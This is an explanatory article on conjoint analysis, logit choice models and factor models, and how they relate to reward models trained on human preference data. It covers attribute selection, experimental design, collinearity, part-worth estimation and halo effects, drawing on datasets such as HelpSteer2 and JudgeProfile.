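# Conjoint analysis and factor models as precedents for decomposing human preferences

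## Two ways to break a preference into parts

Conjoint analysis is a survey method for measuring how much each feature of a product adds to people's desire for it. For example, a market researcher shows students several flats that differ in rent, floor plan and distance from campus, asks which one they would take, and works out from many such choices how much extra rent they would pay for a shorter walk. Factor analysis is a statistical method that psychologists developed for mental tests. It takes many people's answers to many questions and looks for a few hidden dimensions that would explain why certain answers tend to go together. Both methods split overall judgments into parts. The conjoint analyst chooses the parts before the survey, while the factor analyst derives them from the data and then has to interpret them.

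Builders of AI systems have run into the same problem. To train a chatbot, they show human raters two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. A reward model is a neural network that gives any answer a score, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It matters whether an answer scores well for being right or for being long and flattering, but builders can't tell which from the score alone, because it is a single number.

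### Utility as a weighted sum

The simplest way to split a preference is to treat it as a sum. An attribute is a named property on which options differ, such as rent, and a level is one of the values it takes in a study, such as $800 or $900 a month. Utility is the number a model assigns to an option to represent how much a person wants it. A level's part-worth is the amount it adds to utility.

Take AI answers that are correct or wrong, brief or long, and warm or plain. Suppose that for some rater correctness is worth 2.0, brevity 0.5 and warmth 1.0, with wrong, long and plain all counting as zero. Then

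$$u = 2.0\,c + 0.5\,b + 1.0\,w$$

where $c$, $b$ and $w$ equal 1 if the answer is correct, brief or warm, and 0 if not. There are eight kinds of answer, with utilities from 0 to 3.5. A correct, long, plain answer has utility 2.0, and a wrong, brief, warm one has 1.5. This rater would put up with a longer answer to get a warmer one, but brevity and warmth together (1.5) don't make up for an error. A conjoint study is after trade-offs of this sort.

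### From utilities to choices

If people always took the option with the higher utility, the correct, long, plain answer would beat the wrong, brief, warm one every time. Real choices are less tidy. The logit model allows for this by turning the gap between two utilities into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(u_A - u_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the gap is zero. The gap between the two answers above is 0.5, so the correct one wins with probability 0.62. A gap of 2.0 gives 0.88, and the best of the eight answers beats the worst with probability 0.97.

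Economists derive this formula the way Daniel McFadden did in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), a working paper that came out in print in 1974. In the account that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), on awarding him the economics prize, utility has two pieces. The analyst can compute one of them from known characteristics of the options and the person. The other is a remainder that varies between people and that the analyst cannot see. The person just takes the option with the larger total. The analyst treats the remainder as a random draw, and if the draws are independent and follow a particular skewed bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, the logit formula comes out exactly. With more than two options, the probability of choosing option $i$ is

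$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s u_i}}{\sum_j e^{s u_j}}$$

where the scale $s$ shrinks as the spread of the unseen remainder grows. Choices reveal only the product of the scale and the part-worths. Part-worths of 4.0, 1.0 and 2.0 at half the scale would predict the same choices as 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, so analysts usually set $s$ to 1 and read the part-worths relative to the noise.

The psychologists Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce had proposed models of this kind in 1927 and 1959, but they attributed the randomness to the person choosing, while McFadden attributed it to the analyst's ignorance. One-off comparisons fit both explanations equally well. The 38 percent of choices that go to the wrong, brief, warm answer may come from raters who waver, or from a steady minority who prefer it for some reason missing from the model. The difference is substantial for someone training an AI on those choices, because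 averaging removes the effect of wavering but overrules a minority's consistent preference.

The logit is convenient, but it assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. Economists call this assumption independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose raters choose among the correct, long, plain answer and two near-identical copies of the wrong, brief, warm one. We would expect the two copies to split the votes that one copy would have received, leaving the correct answer at about 62 percent. The logit model instead keeps the correct answer's odds against each copy at 1.65 to 1, so its share drops to 45 percent. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the economist Gérard Debreu first raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. McFadden later developed models that relax the assumption, for example by grouping similar options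 together.

Showing raters two answers at a time hides the problem without removing its cause, the assumption that the unobserved parts of the answers' utilities are independent. A correct, long, warm answer has 1.0 more utility than a correct, long, plain one, which has 1.0 more than a wrong, long, warm one. The model therefore gives the better answer a 0.73 probability of being chosen in both comparisons. Raters are probably more consistent in the first, because the two texts are otherwise alike and much of the unobserved utility cancels out.

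### The reward model as a logit model

Statisticians know the two-option logit as the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from its older form, in which every item has a positive strength $p$ and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, which is the logit formula with $r$ in place of $u$. To train a reward model, one takes a prompt $x$, the answer $y_c$ that the rater chose and the answer $y_r$ that the rater rejected, and adjusts the network to reduce the loss

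$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the loss is 0.47 if the rater picked the correct answer and 0.97 if the rater picked the wrong, warm one. Minimizing the loss over a whole dataset is maximum-likelihood estimation, which economists also use to fit the logit. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the preference model in RLHF a binary logit and traces it back to McFadden.

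Some of what econometricians know about the logit therefore applies directly to reward models. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and adding a constant to every score for that prompt changes no prediction, so only score differences within a prompt have meaning. An answer that scores 7 on one question is not necessarily better liked than an answer that scores 4 on another. Rawat adds that, given enough choices, the data identify these differences (fix them uniquely) only over the range of answers that raters compared.

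Conjoint analysis and the usual reward model both compute a score as a weighted sum, but they sum different things. A conjoint analyst chooses a handful of attributes, multiplies each by its part-worth and adds up the results. In the usual reward model, as Lambert describes it, a language model reads the prompt and the answer and converts them into a long list of numbers, its final hidden state. Nobody chose what these numbers represent. A small last layer multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the products.

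### Named basis and latent basis

One formula covers both cases. For person $p$ and option $x$,

$$u_p(x) = w_p \cdot f(x) = \sum_k w_{pk}\, f_k(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is a list of features of the option and $w_p$ is the list of weights that the person puts on them.

In a named basis, the analyst chooses and labels the attributes that make up $f$ before anyone analyses the preference data. The correct, long, plain answer is then $(1, 0, 0)$, the wrong, brief, warm one is $(0, 1, 1)$, and the rater's weights are $(2.0, 0.5, 1.0)$. In a latent basis, the model learns $f$ from the data, and its dimensions have no labels at first. An ordinary reward model has a latent basis, often with several thousand dimensions, and usually drops the subscript $p$ and fits one set of weights for everybody. Pooling raters in this way yields a single score that reflects some rule for combining them, whether or not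 anyone chose that rule, and Rawat points out that it doesn't recover a neutral human preference.

A latent basis can be small and doesn't require a neural network. Rawat describes how Cai and colleagues modeled revenue for a Chinese instant-noodle producer with 176 products. Their model has a table of coefficients, one for each pairing of a product or price variable with a market variable such as region or season, and they assume that a few hidden dimensions generate the whole table. With 200 product and price variables, 50 market variables and 5 hidden dimensions, they would estimate about 1,250 numbers instead of 10,000. In simulations, the method's assortments sold nearly four times as much as the firm's historical ones. Rawat suggests that the dimensions capture things like flavor preferences and price sensitivity, but the method doesn't label them.

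The weights in a named basis are interpretable from the start, but the effect of any attribute the analyst forgot to list ends up in the noise or, worse, in the weight of a listed attribute correlated with it. A latent basis can capture attributes nobody thought of. However, because both $f$ and $w$ are learned from the data, one can rotate or mix the features and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any predicted choice, so a single dimension need not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

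### Where the two approaches came from

The named basis grew out of a dispute over whether psychology could measure anything. In 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that it could not. The committee held that measurement needed an operation like laying rods end to end, and that no such operation exists for likings. Debreu in 1960, and Luce with the statistician John Tukey in 1964, independently found a way to measure without one. They proved that if a person's ranking of combinations (such as a particular rent with a particular location) meets certain conditions, each attribute can be given a numerical scale so that adding the scale values reproduces the ranking. This theory is called additive conjoint measurement.

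Paul Green and Vithala Rao introduced conjoint measurement to marketing in 1971. In a typical study of that decade, respondents ranked or rated printed cards listing four or five attributes, and researchers estimated the part-worths by regression. Shoppers don't rank cards, however, and Jordan Louviere later pioneered studies in which respondents chose among options. These studies linked conjoint analysis to the logit model that McFadden had developed and applied to urban travel demand.

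The latent basis goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and explained this by a single general ability. In the 1930s Thurstone argued that one factor was too few. He worked out how to extract several, and how to choose among the many sets of axes that describe them equally well. His 1927 model of comparisons had preceded the logit, so he contributed to both lineages, though later factor analysts mostly studied test scores and ratings rather than choices.

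### Testing whether preferences add up

Marketing researchers adopted the weighted sum from conjoint measurement but mostly dropped the tests. Conjoint measurement starts by checking whether any sum could reproduce a person's ranking. The easiest condition to state is single cancellation, under which a rater who prefers warm correct answers to plain correct ones must also prefer warm wrong answers to plain wrong ones. Someone who likes warmth in a correct answer but finds it grating in a wrong one violates this condition, so no single part-worth for warmth can describe that person's preferences.

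Double cancellation is less obvious and needs attributes with at least three levels. Suppose answers can be brief, medium or long, and plain, polite or warm, and a rater orders the nine combinations like this, with 9 for the favourite:

| | Plain | Polite | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Medium | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Long | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Single cancellation holds, since warmer beats plainer at every length and shorter beats longer in every tone. Yet no part-worths fit. The rater puts long and polite (3) above medium and plain (2), and medium and warm (8) above brief and polite (7). If utilities were sums, then

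$$\text{long} + \text{polite} > \text{medium} + \text{plain}$$
$$\text{medium} + \text{warm} > \text{brief} + \text{polite}$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling "medium" and "polite", which stand on both sides, gives

$$\text{long} + \text{warm} > \text{brief} + \text{plain}$$

But the rater prefers brief and plain (6) to long and warm (5).

Once single cancellation holds, a three-by-three table allows one test of double cancellation, a four-by-four table 16, and a five-by-five table 100, so attributes with more levels make the testing much stricter. The two-level attributes in the running example allow no such test.

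Preferences can pass the tests and still leave the sizes of the part-worths largely undetermined. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement*, a mathematical paper that credits the additive theory to Debreu and to Luce and Tukey, studies when a finite set of comparisons fixes the scales up to a shift for each attribute and a common stretch. A bare ranking of the eight answers in the running example is far from enough. Part-worths of 10 for correctness, 1 for brevity and 3 for warmth produce the same ranking as 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. The two sets differ in how often people would choose each answer. Under the logit model, the correct, long, plain answer would beat the wrong, brief, warm one 99.8 percent of the time with the first set and 62 percent with the second. The model estimates the sizes from such frequencies, so they depend on its assumption about the noise.

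Noise is also one reason why few people used conjoint measurement. A single slip by a rater violates its conditions, though statisticians have since built versions that allow for error. Conjoint analysts usually assume additivity, use a logit model to treat inconsistent choices as noise, and add a product term where they suspect that two attributes interact. If warmth were worth 1.0 in a correct answer and −0.5 in a wrong one, the model would need a weight of −0.5 on $w$ and a product term $1.5\,c\,w$. An analyst who doesn't suspect the interaction still gets a set of part-worths and mistakes the misfit for noise.

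When the basis is latent, additivity is no longer testable. A flexible enough network can learn a feature for answers that are both warm and wrong, so a weighted sum of learned features can reproduce any ranking. One can still check whether the network's scores add up over correctness, brevity and warmth by scoring answers that differ only in those qualities. Because every answer gets a single score, the predicted preferences still cannot be circular, with A favoured over B, B over C and C over A. People's choices are sometimes circular, and Rawat lists training methods better suited to that case, including Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the problem as a game over pairwise comparisons.

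## Choosing the attributes and building the comparisons

Before a conjoint analyst can estimate part-worths, someone has to decide which attributes respondents will see and in what combinations. These decisions limit what anyone can learn from the respondents' choices, however good the statistical model is.

### Finding the attributes

Health researchers, who usually call choice-based conjoint studies discrete choice experiments, have published some of the most detailed accounts of this stage. Wei, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preoperative information needs and preferences of refractive surgery patients*, studied what patients in China want to be told before surgery to correct their eyesight. They started with 10 attributes from earlier publications, and 12 interviews brought the total to 11. Ten experts then revised the list, and 71 people ranked the remaining attributes by importance.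 This left seven attributes, including how long the briefing lasts and how many days before surgery it takes place. The researchers tested these on 119 patients before the main survey.

Interviews are worth doing because published lists leave out some attributes. *Choice experiments in non-market value analysis* (Koemle and Yu, 2020) describes a team in Malawi that held focus groups on health insurance because a literature review could miss what mattered locally. The team dropped attributes that overlapped with others, that mattered little, or on which everyone in the focus groups leaned the same way, and told respondents to assume a standard level for each. *Developing attributes and attribute-levels for a discrete choice experiment* describes a pilot with 49 people that tested whether the wording and the levels made sense.

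Koemle and Yu also list four requirements from the health economist Joanna Coast and colleagues. An attribute should matter to the decision, but not so much that hardly anyone chooses against it. It shouldn't be part of the respondent's own personality. It also shouldn't be too close to what the study is trying to measure, so overall utility can't be one of the attributes.

Many studies take less care. Bauermeister, Golub and colleagues (2026), in *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies*, reviewed 50 studies and found that only 40 percent described interviews or advisory work done specifically for the study. Sixty percent reported testing whether respondents understood the questions.

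The number of levels can also distort the result. Green and Srinivasan (1990), in *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing*, report that the relative importance of price rose by seven percentage points when researchers added two intermediate prices to the original three without changing the range. They suggest that the extra levels drew respondents' attention to price. If one attribute has five levels and another has two, part of the reported difference in their importance may therefore come from the study's design.

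Each attribute should also contain only one idea. *What Catches the Eye?* (Das, Pelia and colleagues, 2026) showed 65 people pairs of infographics about unemployment and found that "comparison type" accounted for 58.5 percent of the variation in preference. Its three levels were no comparison, the US average, and a percentage scale. The average gives readers a benchmark, whereas the scale only helps them read the chart. No infographic had both, so the study could not separate how much each idea contributed.

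### When the list gets too long

Most attribute lists are short. The studies reviewed in *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment* (2026) typically used four to seven attributes, with two to four levels each, and none used more than ten attributes.

One reason is that a study may collect too few judgments to estimate a separate part-worth for every level. Green and Srinivasan note that in the average commercial study of the 1980s, each respondent judged 16 profiles (descriptions of whole products) on eight attributes with three levels each. Estimating all the part-worths would require 17 numbers per person, counting the constant, from 16 judgments.

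The other reason to limit the number of attributes is attention, though the evidence suggests that people can cope with more than is customary. *Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2021) tested how many attributes people can handle before they start taking shortcuts. The study added filler attributes whose values respondents could not guess from the main ones, such as the name of a candidate's elementary school. Related attributes would have muddied the test by changing what the main ones mean to people. For example, a voter who sees a candidate's position on gay marriage no longer has to guess it from the party label. Even with 35 fillers, the effects of the main attributes held fairly steady and the choices became only modestly less predictable. But these were opt-in online samples reading tidy tables, and it's doubtful that the result extends to raters who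 have to judge 35 qualities of a long text.

Analysts with more attributes than they can show at once have several options:

- Partial profiles hold some attributes constant across the options in a question, so that respondents compare only the rest. Koemle and Yu cite an estimate that this costs 10 to 20 percent in statistical efficiency, which more careful answers may make up for.
- Bridging gives each respondent several sets of cards with different but overlapping attributes. *Individualized Hybrid Models for Conjoint Analysis* lists it among the remedies and compares four hybrid models, which combine direct ratings of attributes with judgments of whole products, in an industry study with 15 attributes.
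- Self-explication drops the profiles and asks people directly how much each attribute matters. Srinivasan and Netzer (2007), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences*, had a computer choose the questions as the respondent went along. For digital cameras with twelve attributes, its predictions of people's top choices were 35 to 52 percent better than those of three rival methods.

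### Which combinations to show

A full factorial design includes every combination of levels. The running example has only eight kinds of answer, and Das and colleagues could use all 18 versions of their infographic. But the number of combinations grows quickly with more attributes and levels. In *Patient willingness to pay and preference for cervical cancer treatments*, five attributes with three levels each gave 243 possible treatments, which the researchers cut to ten questions with three options each.

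They did so with an orthogonal design, a selection in which no attribute correlates with any other. For the running example, four answers are enough:

| Correct | Brief | Warm | Utility | Utility if warmth grates in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 0 |

Suppose the rater could report utilities directly. The correct answers average 2.75 and the wrong ones 0.75, and subtracting the two recovers the part-worth of 2.0 for correctness. The same subtraction recovers 0.5 for brevity and 1.0 for warmth.

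Using four answers instead of all eight depends on utilities adding up. The last column shows a rater who values warmth at 1.0 in a correct answer and −0.5 in a wrong one. The brief answers average 1.25 and the long ones 1.5, so brevity seems to lower utility by 0.25, although this rater values it at 0.5. The brief answers in this design are exactly those that are either correct or warm but not both, so the estimate for brevity also includes the interaction between correctness and warmth. All eight answers together would give the right figure. Analysts often accept the risk, since Green and Srinivasan found that models with interaction terms often predict worse, because the extra terms reduce accuracy more than the added realism improves it.

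A D-efficient design aims at precision instead of zero correlation. For pairs and a logit model, the information that a set of comparisons provides about the part-worths is

$$I = \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\, d_n d_n^{\top}$$

where $d_n$ lists the attribute differences in pair $n$ and $p_n$ is the predicted probability that the first option wins. The designer searches for the set of pairs that minimizes the determinant of $I^{-1}$, a measure of the joint uncertainty about all the part-worths. The factor $p(1-p)$ reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the options are evenly matched. If the best of the eight answers faces the worst, $p$ is 0.97 and the factor falls to 0.03. Evenly matched options must still differ, because two identical answers make $d$ zero.

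That pair of best and worst is dominated, meaning one option is at least as good on every attribute. Respondents don't have to trade anything off, so the analyst learns little. Some researchers include such a pair anyway to catch people who aren't reading. *A Systematic Review of Discrete Choice Experiment Studies in Rheumatoid Arthritis* reports six studies that did this. Wei and colleagues asked the same question twice instead, and a quarter of their 567 patients gave inconsistent answers.

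The designer needs $p_n$ before the survey, but it depends on the part-worths the survey is supposed to measure. Wei and colleagues therefore used an orthogonal design in a pilot and used its rough estimates to build a D-efficient design for the main study. Bayesian designs average over a range of plausible part-worths, so one bad guess does less harm. In one simulation that Koemle and Yu describe, a D-efficient design with 31 questions did as well as an orthogonal one with 243. However, *Experimental design issues in choice-based conjoint applied to patient choice in healthcare* reports a randomized trial with schizophrenia patients that found no detectable overall difference between the estimates from the two kinds of design.

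Political scientists often have a computer pick the level of every attribute at random for each profile, so that the attributes are uncorrelated on average. They then report how much changing one attribute raises a profile's chance of being chosen, averaged over all the other attributes shown.

### Attributes that move together, or not at all

All these designs guard against the same failure. Suppose that every warm answer in a dataset is long and every plain one is brief, so that $b = 1 - w$. The utility formula from the running example becomes

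$$u = 2.0\,c + 0.5\,(1-w) + 1.0\,w = 0.5 + 2.0\,c + 0.5\,w$$

The constant cancels in any comparison, leaving only the gap of 0.5 between the part-worths of warmth and brevity. Part-worths of 0 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth therefore predict the same choices as part-worths of 3.0 and 3.5. In the first case the rater doesn't care about length, and in the second length matters more to the rater than correctness. More comparisons of the same kind would not show which case is true.

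The effects of imperfectly correlated attributes can still be estimated, but less precisely. In a linear regression with two attributes, a correlation of $r$ between them multiplies the variance of each estimate by $1/(1-r^2)$, which is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.9. Some attributes go together in the real world, such as a car's power and its fuel consumption. Green and Srinivasan suggest merging such attributes into one "superattribute", or deleting the absurd combinations and accepting some correlation.

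The part-worth of an attribute that never varies can't be estimated. If all answers are correct, the 2.0 for correctness appears on both sides of every comparison and cancels, so a part-worth of 0 or 200 would fit equally well. For reward models, the attribute has to vary within pairs. If a chatbot gets both answers right on easy questions and both wrong on hard ones, correctness varies across the dataset, but the choices still contain no information about its part-worth.

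### Comparisons nobody designed

Reward-model builders usually take their pairs from whatever language models produce. If a chatbot's longer answers also tend to be warmer and more accurate, then length, warmth and accuracy will be correlated in the data. Dominated pairs are probably common too, since a strong model's answer can easily beat a weak model's on every attribute.

Repeated training can make the problem worse. In online preference learning, a model writes new answers, an automatic judge picks the winners, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, found that the mix of features in the answers drifted further from the original human preferences with each round. As the disfavoured features become rarer, new comparisons contain less evidence about them.

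Their remedy resembles an experimental design. They defined five domains, such as style and tone, with five named features each, and assigned features to every prompt to keep the original mix. They then turned the features into a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model. Answers generated with the same system prompt were too similar to judge well, so they wrote a separate one for each answer.

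### HelpSteer2 as a case

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset that shows what happens to named attributes without an experimental design. It has 10,681 prompts, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and two answers to each, mainly from NVIDIA's own models. For some answers the researchers drew style labels at random, the closest the project came to a designed experiment. At least three raters scored every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The table compares the results with the original HelpSteer dataset, whose answers came from a single older model.

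| | Standard deviation, HelpSteer | Standard deviation, HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.98 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Helpfulness is an overall judgment, so including it as an attribute comes close to breaking the rule against listing utility among the attributes. Correctness nearly duplicates helpfulness. The two have a correlation of 0.94, so correctness leaves 11 percent of the variance in helpfulness unexplained.

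The drop in coherence's correlation with helpfulness doesn't show that coherence became less important. A correlation equals the slope of the line through the data times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so it can fall just because an attribute varies less. The better models of 2024 almost always wrote coherently, and the average coherence score rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4. Calculating the slopes from the table shows that an extra point of coherence went with 0.81 more points of helpfulness in the old dataset and 0.97 in the new one. Wang and colleagues also attribute the drop to the shortage of incoherent answers. A reward model trained on such data has few examples from which to learn how much incoherence reduces helpfulness.

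Asking people for their reasons doesn't solve this problem. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) has participants rate, from 1 to 100, how much different attributes mattered when they chose one chatbot answer over others. Being well written and coherent averaged 82.5, ahead of being factual (79.3) and safe (72.1). If those answers were as uniformly coherent as the ones in HelpSteer2, coherence can't have decided many of the choices, even if people cited it sincerely.

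### Is it a halo?

The correlation of 0.94 might also reflect the halo effect, which psychologists have studied since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), quoting earlier work, defines it as "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". A rater who likes an answer may score it higher on every attribute, including correctness.

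Ratings of correctness and helpfulness may also correlate without a halo effect, because wrong answers usually aren't helpful. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring by people and language models, warns that raw correlations between traits mostly reflect real differences in ability and don't by themselves show a halo. Corrected measures aren't very dependable either, since the same human raters in that audit had halo scores of 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

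A rough calculation suggests that HelpSteer2 raters' errors on helpfulness and correctness were correlated. Agreement between raters was about 0.79 on each attribute. If that figure measures the reliability of one rating, the average of three has a reliability of $3(0.79)/(1+2(0.79)) = 0.92$. If the errors were unrelated, the expected correlation between the two averages would be at most 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The actual correlation is 0.94. The difference is small, and a halo effect isn't the only possible cause, since a rater who overlooks a factual error will reasonably score the answer too high on both.

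When language models rate several attributes together, their scores can be much more strongly correlated than human scores. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) compared scores for the coherence and factual consistency of summaries. Human scores for the two attributes correlated at 0.32, while GPT-4's correlated at 0.98 when it wrote all its scores in one output, because each score influenced the ones after it.

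Later projects have mostly responded by separating the judgments. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, has its AI judges consider one criterion at a time. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) takes a different approach with human raters. One of its measures describes the model behind an answer by other participants' ratings of it, after removing the part of those ratings that the participants' own priorities predict.

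The largest effort, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers. The judges considered each attribute in a separate query, then repeated the query with the answers in swapped order. A judgment counted only if both queries favored the same answer. Two small models were left out because they mostly picked whichever answer came second. Among the remaining judges, those who preferred opposite answers overall still agreed on 86 percent of the attribute comparisons that counted, compared with 92 percent for those who preferred the same answer. If a single overall impression determined every attribute judgment, judges with opposite verdicts should have disagreed on the attributes too. However, their agreement was only 64 percent on factual accuracy and 66 percent on whether the final answer was correct. A halo effect could explain that, but so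 could judges preferring whichever answer they believe to be right, the same ambiguity as in HelpSteer2.

### From five attributes to 87

Cao and colleagues use 87 attributes in 14 families. Correctness, a single attribute in HelpSteer2, is a family of 11 in their set, including factual accuracy, logical validity and instruction adherence. Other families cover communication, creativity, social qualities such as warmth and empathy, and alignment, which includes sycophancy and refusal tendency.

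AI judges don't get bored, so the limits that keep conjoint lists short don't apply in the same way, but a long list still has drawbacks, most obviously the computation it requires. Comparing 50,013 pairs on 87 attributes, with 21 judges and both orders of each pair, takes 182.7 million queries. Many of these yield nothing usable. Even excluding the two small models, judges gave the same clear answer in both orders only 27 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the judge.

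Long lists also bring back collinearity, because they fill up with near-synonyms. This list includes "depth", "detail level", "elaboration" and "explanatory depth", and in most pairs the option with more of one probably has more of the others. Even a short list can have several names for the same quality. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts at consulting tasks on five criteria and found the scores so strongly correlated that the criteria probably measure only two or three underlying factors.

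Using more than six attributes improved prediction only slightly. Cao and colleagues fitted attribute weights to the preferences recorded in existing datasets, using 6, 12 and 87 attributes for four judges. Going from 6 to 12 raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1 percentage point, and going from 12 to 87 raised it by less than half a point. One judge's accuracy was 73.3 percent with 6 attributes, 74.2 percent with 12 and 74.3 percent with 87. A dozen attributes would therefore be enough for most purposes, but the researchers chose the dozen separately for each judge and dataset, by first fitting all 87 and keeping those with the largest weights.

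## Estimating how much each attribute counts

After collecting people's choices, the analyst estimates the part-worths that make those choices most probable. Concluding that "correctness matters twice as much as warmth" takes more care, because the results also depend on which levels the study showed and how consistently people chose.

### From choices to part-worths

The analyst first turns levels into numbers. One level of each attribute is the reference, and every other level gets a dummy variable, which equals 1 if the option has that level and 0 otherwise. In the running example, the reference levels are "wrong", "long" and "plain". A tone attribute with the levels "plain", "polite" and "warm" would need two dummies. Each part-worth measures the gap between a level and the reference, so if "warm" were the reference in the running example, "plain" would get −1.0 and the predictions would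 stay the same.

Numerical attributes can also be coded as dummy variables. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, showed 311 people pairs of hypothetical presidential candidates, each with one of six ages. They estimated a separate effect for each of the other five ages relative to 36. A single effect per year of age would have forced the step from 45 to 52 to count as much as the step from 68 to 75.

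When two answers differ in one attribute only, estimation is simple. The logit formula turns a utility gap into a probability, and taking the logarithm of the odds reverses it:

$$u_A - u_B = \log\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{1-P(A \text{ over } B)}$$

Suppose raters judge many pairs of this kind, with the following results:

| The answers differ only in | Winner | Share of wins | Odds | Log-odds |
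|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Correct | 88% | 7.3 | 1.99 |
| Brevity | Brief | 62% | 1.6 | 0.49 |
| Warmth | Warm | 73% | 2.7 | 0.99 |

Apart from rounding, these are the part-worths of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 that the example started from.

Most pairs differ in several attributes at once, so the analyst has to estimate all the part-worths together. Let $d_n$ list the attribute differences in pair $n$, let $y_n$ be 1 if the rater chose the first option and 0 otherwise, and let $\beta$ be the list of part-worths. The computer searches for the $\beta$ that maximizes the log-likelihood

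$$\ell(\beta) = \sum_n \Big[\, y_n \log \sigma(\beta \cdot d_n) + (1-y_n)\log\big(1-\sigma(\beta \cdot d_n)\big)\Big]$$

If we replace $\beta \cdot d_n$ with a network's score difference, this log-likelihood becomes the reward-model loss with its sign reversed. At the maximum, $\sum_n (y_n - p_n)\,d_n = 0$, where $p_n$ is the predicted probability. This means that across all pairs with one warm answer and one plain answer, the predicted number of wins for the warm answers equals the actual number.

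If the correct answer wins every pair, there is no best-fitting part-worth for correctness, because a larger one always fits slightly better. The software stops at some very large number. This happens easily in small studies with lopsided pairs, and analysts deal with it by penalizing large part-worths.

With 100 choices per row of the table, the standard error, $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, is 0.31 for correctness and 0.21 for brevity, so the 95 percent interval for brevity runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Even that interval is too narrow if the same people made many of the choices, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. In *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026) reanalyzed a study in which each respondent made about 13 choices, and found that allowing for this resemblance multiplied the standard errors by 3.72. A preference dataset in which a few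 dozen raters each judged thousands of pairs may therefore contain far less evidence about people in general than its size suggests.

### Reading a coefficient

A part-worth of 1.0 for warmth multiplies an answer's odds of winning by $e^{1.0}$, or 2.7, whatever the other attributes are. The effect in percentage points depends on how likely the answer already was to win. Warmth raises the chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent if the answers are otherwise evenly matched, but only from 88 to 95 percent if the answer is already ahead by 2.0.

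Ratios of part-worths are often easier to interpret than the part-worths themselves. If $100 more in monthly rent lowers a flat's utility by 0.4 and a shorter walk to campus raises it by 0.6, students would pay up to $150 more a month for the shorter walk. Researchers can also use ratios when no attribute is a price. In the study with 13 choices per person, Americans chose between candidates for state legislatures. Acharya and colleagues estimated that voters would give up 93 percent of the benefit of having a candidate from their own party to avoid one who would prosecute journalists, and 66 percent to avoid one who would gerrymander ten seats.

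### Importance depends on the levels shown

Clients usually want one number per attribute. The standard measure of an attribute's importance is its range, the gap between its highest and lowest part-worths, divided by the sum of all the attributes' ranges. In the running example, the ranges are 2.0 for correctness, 0.5 for brevity and 1.0 for warmth, so their importances are 57, 14 and 29 percent.

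Now suppose the researchers replace the wrong answers with answers that contain a small slip, which lowers an answer's utility by only 0.8. The ranges become 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0, and the importances 35, 22 and 43 percent. Warmth is now the most important attribute, although the raters' preferences have not changed. The claim that tone matters more than accuracy therefore means little unless we know how inaccurate the worst answers were. In reward-model data, correctness would appear to lose importance as models stop making serious errors, much as coherence seemed to in HelpSteer2.

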